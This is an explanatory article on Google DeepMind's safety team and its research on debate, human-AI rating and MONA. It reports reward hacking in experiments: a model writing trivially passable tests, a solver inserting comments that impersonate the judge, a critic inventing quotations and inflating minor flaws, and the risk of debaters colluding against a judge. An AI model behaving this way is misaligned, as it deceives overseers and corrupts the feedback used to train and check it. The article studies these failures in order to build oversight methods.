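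ASAT can't insist that its successful projects be used in Gemini. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the team's role is advisory. If Shah thought a model was unsafe to launch, Shah would go to Dragan, who could take the recommendation higher, but Pichai could overrule it. When Shah recorded the interview, soon after the launch of Gemini 3 Pro, Dragan was still Shah's manager but had moved from head of safety to co-lead of Gemini post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Shah didn't want a veto, and thought that a safety team should give decision-makers the right information instead of treating the company as an opponent.

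According to Shah, the bigger obstacle is that Gemini is hard to change. Google has to produce a single model that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, speaking many languages and running fast. A change that makes the model safer can make it worse at something unrelated, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah said DeepMind does care about safety, but advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic and to show exactly what a change requires and why it won't damage anything else.

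Datasets, measurements, tests and monitors are relatively easy to adopt, and filters outside the model are easier to update than the model itself. A method that combines a model's internal signals with the software around it is much harder to adopt, because several teams have to cooperate. Even probes, which take little compute to run, required complex changes to Google's systems. Shah and Farquhar credit the Frontier Safety Framework with getting that work started well before Google needed it.

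By these standards, debate is probably one of the harder methods to adopt. It would change the scores that shape the model's weights, and the 2025 paper notes that it requires training models over many turns in a game with an extremely complex range of strategies. Judges also have a harder job than ordinary raters because they must decide between two opposing arguments. Human judges have limited patience for this, and AI judges may need a lot of extra training.

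## How much of the 2024 programme has been carried out?

Two of the steps that ASAT planned in August 2024 had led to published results by late 2026. The theorists published first, with new debate rules. The experimenters then published work in which they trained the debaters but deliberately left the judge untrained. In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar wrote that most of the team's effort was going into debate experiments that it had not yet published.

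### New rules for debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed rules under which an honest debater can beat an obfuscated argument without finding its false part. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from that claim until it reaches one a person can check. The prover gains points if it is right about the direction of the error and loses points if it is wrong, with more points at stake when the error is larger.

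In the earlier example of a 600-digit number falsely claimed to be prime, suppose the prover splits the possible factors into ten ranges and states that none contains a factor. The estimator can determine that one of these ten statements is false, but not which. It gives each statement a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. If the prover picks a range and challenges the 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 when the range is empty and loses 0.9 when the factor is there. The prover can't find the factor either, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

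To win, an honest prover must know the right answer to every smaller claim it raises. Its argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the parts can't greatly affect the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is fairly small. For example, the claim might be that most published studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, a single flawed one would be enough, and *ρ* would be 50.

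An honest prover with only unstable arguments may lose even though it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their rules can't separate true unstable arguments from false ones, and it is safer to reject both. The method therefore suits software with many overlapping tests better than a long mathematical proof, which one wrong step can ruin. Each split must also have few parts, since the proven limit on the estimator's work grows more than eightfold with each extra part.

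The first version of the main theorem contained an error in its definition of stability. Three co-authors from Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed it, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026. The same three then wrote a simpler set of rules with Brown-Cohen. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the second debater either show that an argument is too unstable, which wins the debate at once, or choose a part to examine further.

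In the drug example, the second debater can choose a favourable study at random. If the conclusion is false, about a quarter of those studies must be flawed, so the debater has roughly a one-in-four chance of picking a flawed one. With three levels of claims, each split into 99 parts, the chance drops to 1 in 64. Repeating the debate about 300 times would still expose the false claim 99% of the time, whereas an exhaustive check would cover 970,299 items.

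The earlier rules guarantee a good result only on average over many questions. Under the newer rules, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules that treat human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on these problems, so theorists who want to go further will have to assume something about how people judge.

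### Help for human raters

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied how to get better judgements from people. They had 475 people and an AI fact-checker assess 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of the human raters was right on 80.6%. The researchers measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and checking how often the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. When people decided those sentences and the AI decided the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%. The gain was small because those sentences made up only 15% of the total.

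The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. The only one that clearly worked was showing raters the AI's search results and quotations from its sources. This evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

Raters trusted the AI too much when it explained more. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they scored about 86% if the AI was right but did worse than unassisted raters if it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A verdict with a confidence score also misled raters. One of the nine versions was a short debate between two AI write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts. This avoided overtrust but did not make raters more accurate, perhaps because they ignored the debate.

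When raters had evidence, the combined accuracy of people and AI rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of the increase may be due to practice, because the raters with evidence worked in a later round and could have done the task before. By a third round, the average unassisted rater's accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped, and the full write-up with verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

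Rishub Jain, now at Sampura Research, led a larger follow-up outside Google, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. People scored 62.5% and the AI 65.3%, but they made different mistakes, so choosing the correct answer whenever either gave it would have scored 78.0%. The automatic methods for choosing between them did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone. AI assistance also made people less useful as a check, because their accuracy on questions that the AI got wrong fell from over 36% to under 22%. Both forms of assistance offered raters possible answers, so Shi and colleagues did not test whether evidence alone would have helped.

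### Removing the incentive to plan a cheat

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to prevent some reward hacking without a stronger overseer. In one experiment, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training adds the rewards from both steps, so the model learned to write tests that almost any program would pass. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) scores each step separately. The reward for the tests includes an overseer's estimate of how useful they will be later, but leaves out any reward the program later receives. Making the tests easy therefore doesn't increase the model's reward for writing them, even if the overseer would never have noticed the trick.

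MONA prevented the hack in this experiment, but hacking returned in a separate test where the overseer's approval depended on how the plan turned out. MONA can't prevent a cheat that takes only one step, such as flattering the user, so it would need something like debate alongside it. MONA may also stop a model from learning excellent plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems, because they think the danger from incomprehensible plans is still limited.

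### Training with debate

The 2024 experiments had only prompted existing models to debate. In August 2026 the team published its first results from training models to win debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class for both sides. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training on scores that another model gives.) The model answers a competition mathematics problem as the solver, and argues that the solution is wrong as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both texts and decides whether the answer is correct. This judge is not trained. The researchers use the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run.

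The judge votes eight times on each debate, and each side's reward is its share of the votes. If six votes favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Averaging the votes makes the reward less noisy than a single verdict.

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the solver with the same judge but no critic. They also trained it directly on the true answers, to estimate the best result a judge could produce.

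| Source of the training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without debate | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, with debate | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Before rounding, training on true answers scored 77.30 and training without debate scored 72.63, a gap of 4.67 points. Debate scored 74.74, which closed 2.11 points, or 45%, of that gap. The percentage is rough because it depends on a single run with true answers. If that run had peaked one point lower, debate would have closed 57% of the gap.

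Stable accuracy matters more than the two-point gain. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising, whereas with a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. The table compares each method at its peak accuracy, which Kenton and colleagues could identify only because they had the correct answers. A company training a model to do open-ended research would not have such answers to check against, so it might stop training too late and end up with a model that had become worse at the task and better at fooling the judge.

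Without debate, the solver began to use crude tricks, inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. This behaviour did not develop in the main debate runs, although the solver still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

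Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. The solver then learned to fool it much sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary tests, the extra turn did not help the normal judge. This lends some support to the idea that debate can make up for a judge's weakness, but the critic invented quotations during the debates, and the solver answered with accusations in capital letters.

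In another test, the researchers prompted the solver to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction because it was easier to win with correct solutions, and accuracy recovered to a similar peak. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

### The critic and the judge

The critic also misled the judge. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The published results depend on limits of 50, 100 or 150 words. Even with these limits, the critic used bold text and called small flaws catastrophic. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did, because it received more reward for attacking them.

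In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team's post about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton do not consider a dishonest critic a problem in itself, because developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the case regardless of guilt. They are less comfortable with the 150-word limit, since it may also exclude a serious criticism that takes longer to explain. Debate would also fail if the two sides cooperated to fool the judge, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to start with models that are not yet misaligned enough to do so.

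The judge may be the larger obstacle. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time with the true answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. The paper does not show whether a trained judge, which ASAT was already working on in 2024, would do better.

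It also doesn't show that debate works outside mathematics. A critic can point to an incorrect sum, but a judge of writing or policy advice may find it much harder to reject a persuasive bad answer. The judge here also had to decide only whether the final answer was right. That answer might be correct by luck even if the critic finds a mistake in the reasoning, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself, which debate is meant to make unnecessary.

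### Other groups' results

Wells and colleagues (2026), working outside Google, ran a similar experiment at about the same time and found that the critic increasingly exploited the judge. They trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems, with a small Llama model as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected a growing share of correct ones. In a version with two critic turns, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

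Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen could already solve most of these problems, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting how much it could write. Kenton and colleagues see their own harder problems and stronger models as a more realistic test. The length of the critiques may also explain part of the difference. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, or very roughly 575 words, and Google DeepMind's critic also dominated when it could write at length. Both groups found that a solver can improve while its critic misleads the judge, but it is unclear how long the solver can keep improving under those conditions.

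Findings also differ on whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit over the judge alone when they used a fixed critic in preliminary runs. But they cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by generating several critiques and selecting the most successful. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing it this way added little.

### The goal for 2025

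In February 2025 Shah hoped the team would show by the end of the year that some form of debate beats strong baselines on a realistic, challenging task. Shah allowed one artificial element, a deliberately weak source of feedback. This was one of six listed goals, and Shah expected to achieve four or five of them in spirit.

The team published its result about eight months after that deadline. The task was challenging, since even training on true answers left more than a fifth of the problems unsolved. The baseline was reasonably strong. Kenton and colleagues tried two other ways of training without a critic, one that showed the judge two solutions at once and one that made the solver number its steps, and both did worse than the baseline. The work is weakest on the requirement that the task be "realistic". The models and training methods resemble those a company would use, but nobody needs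 debate for problems whose answers a program can check. The team therefore broadly met the goal, though late, only if competition mathematics counts as a realistic task.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to reduce the critic's tricks and to move on to tasks without clear right answers. To measure progress on those tasks, they suggest training smaller models and using the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, in place of the true answers.
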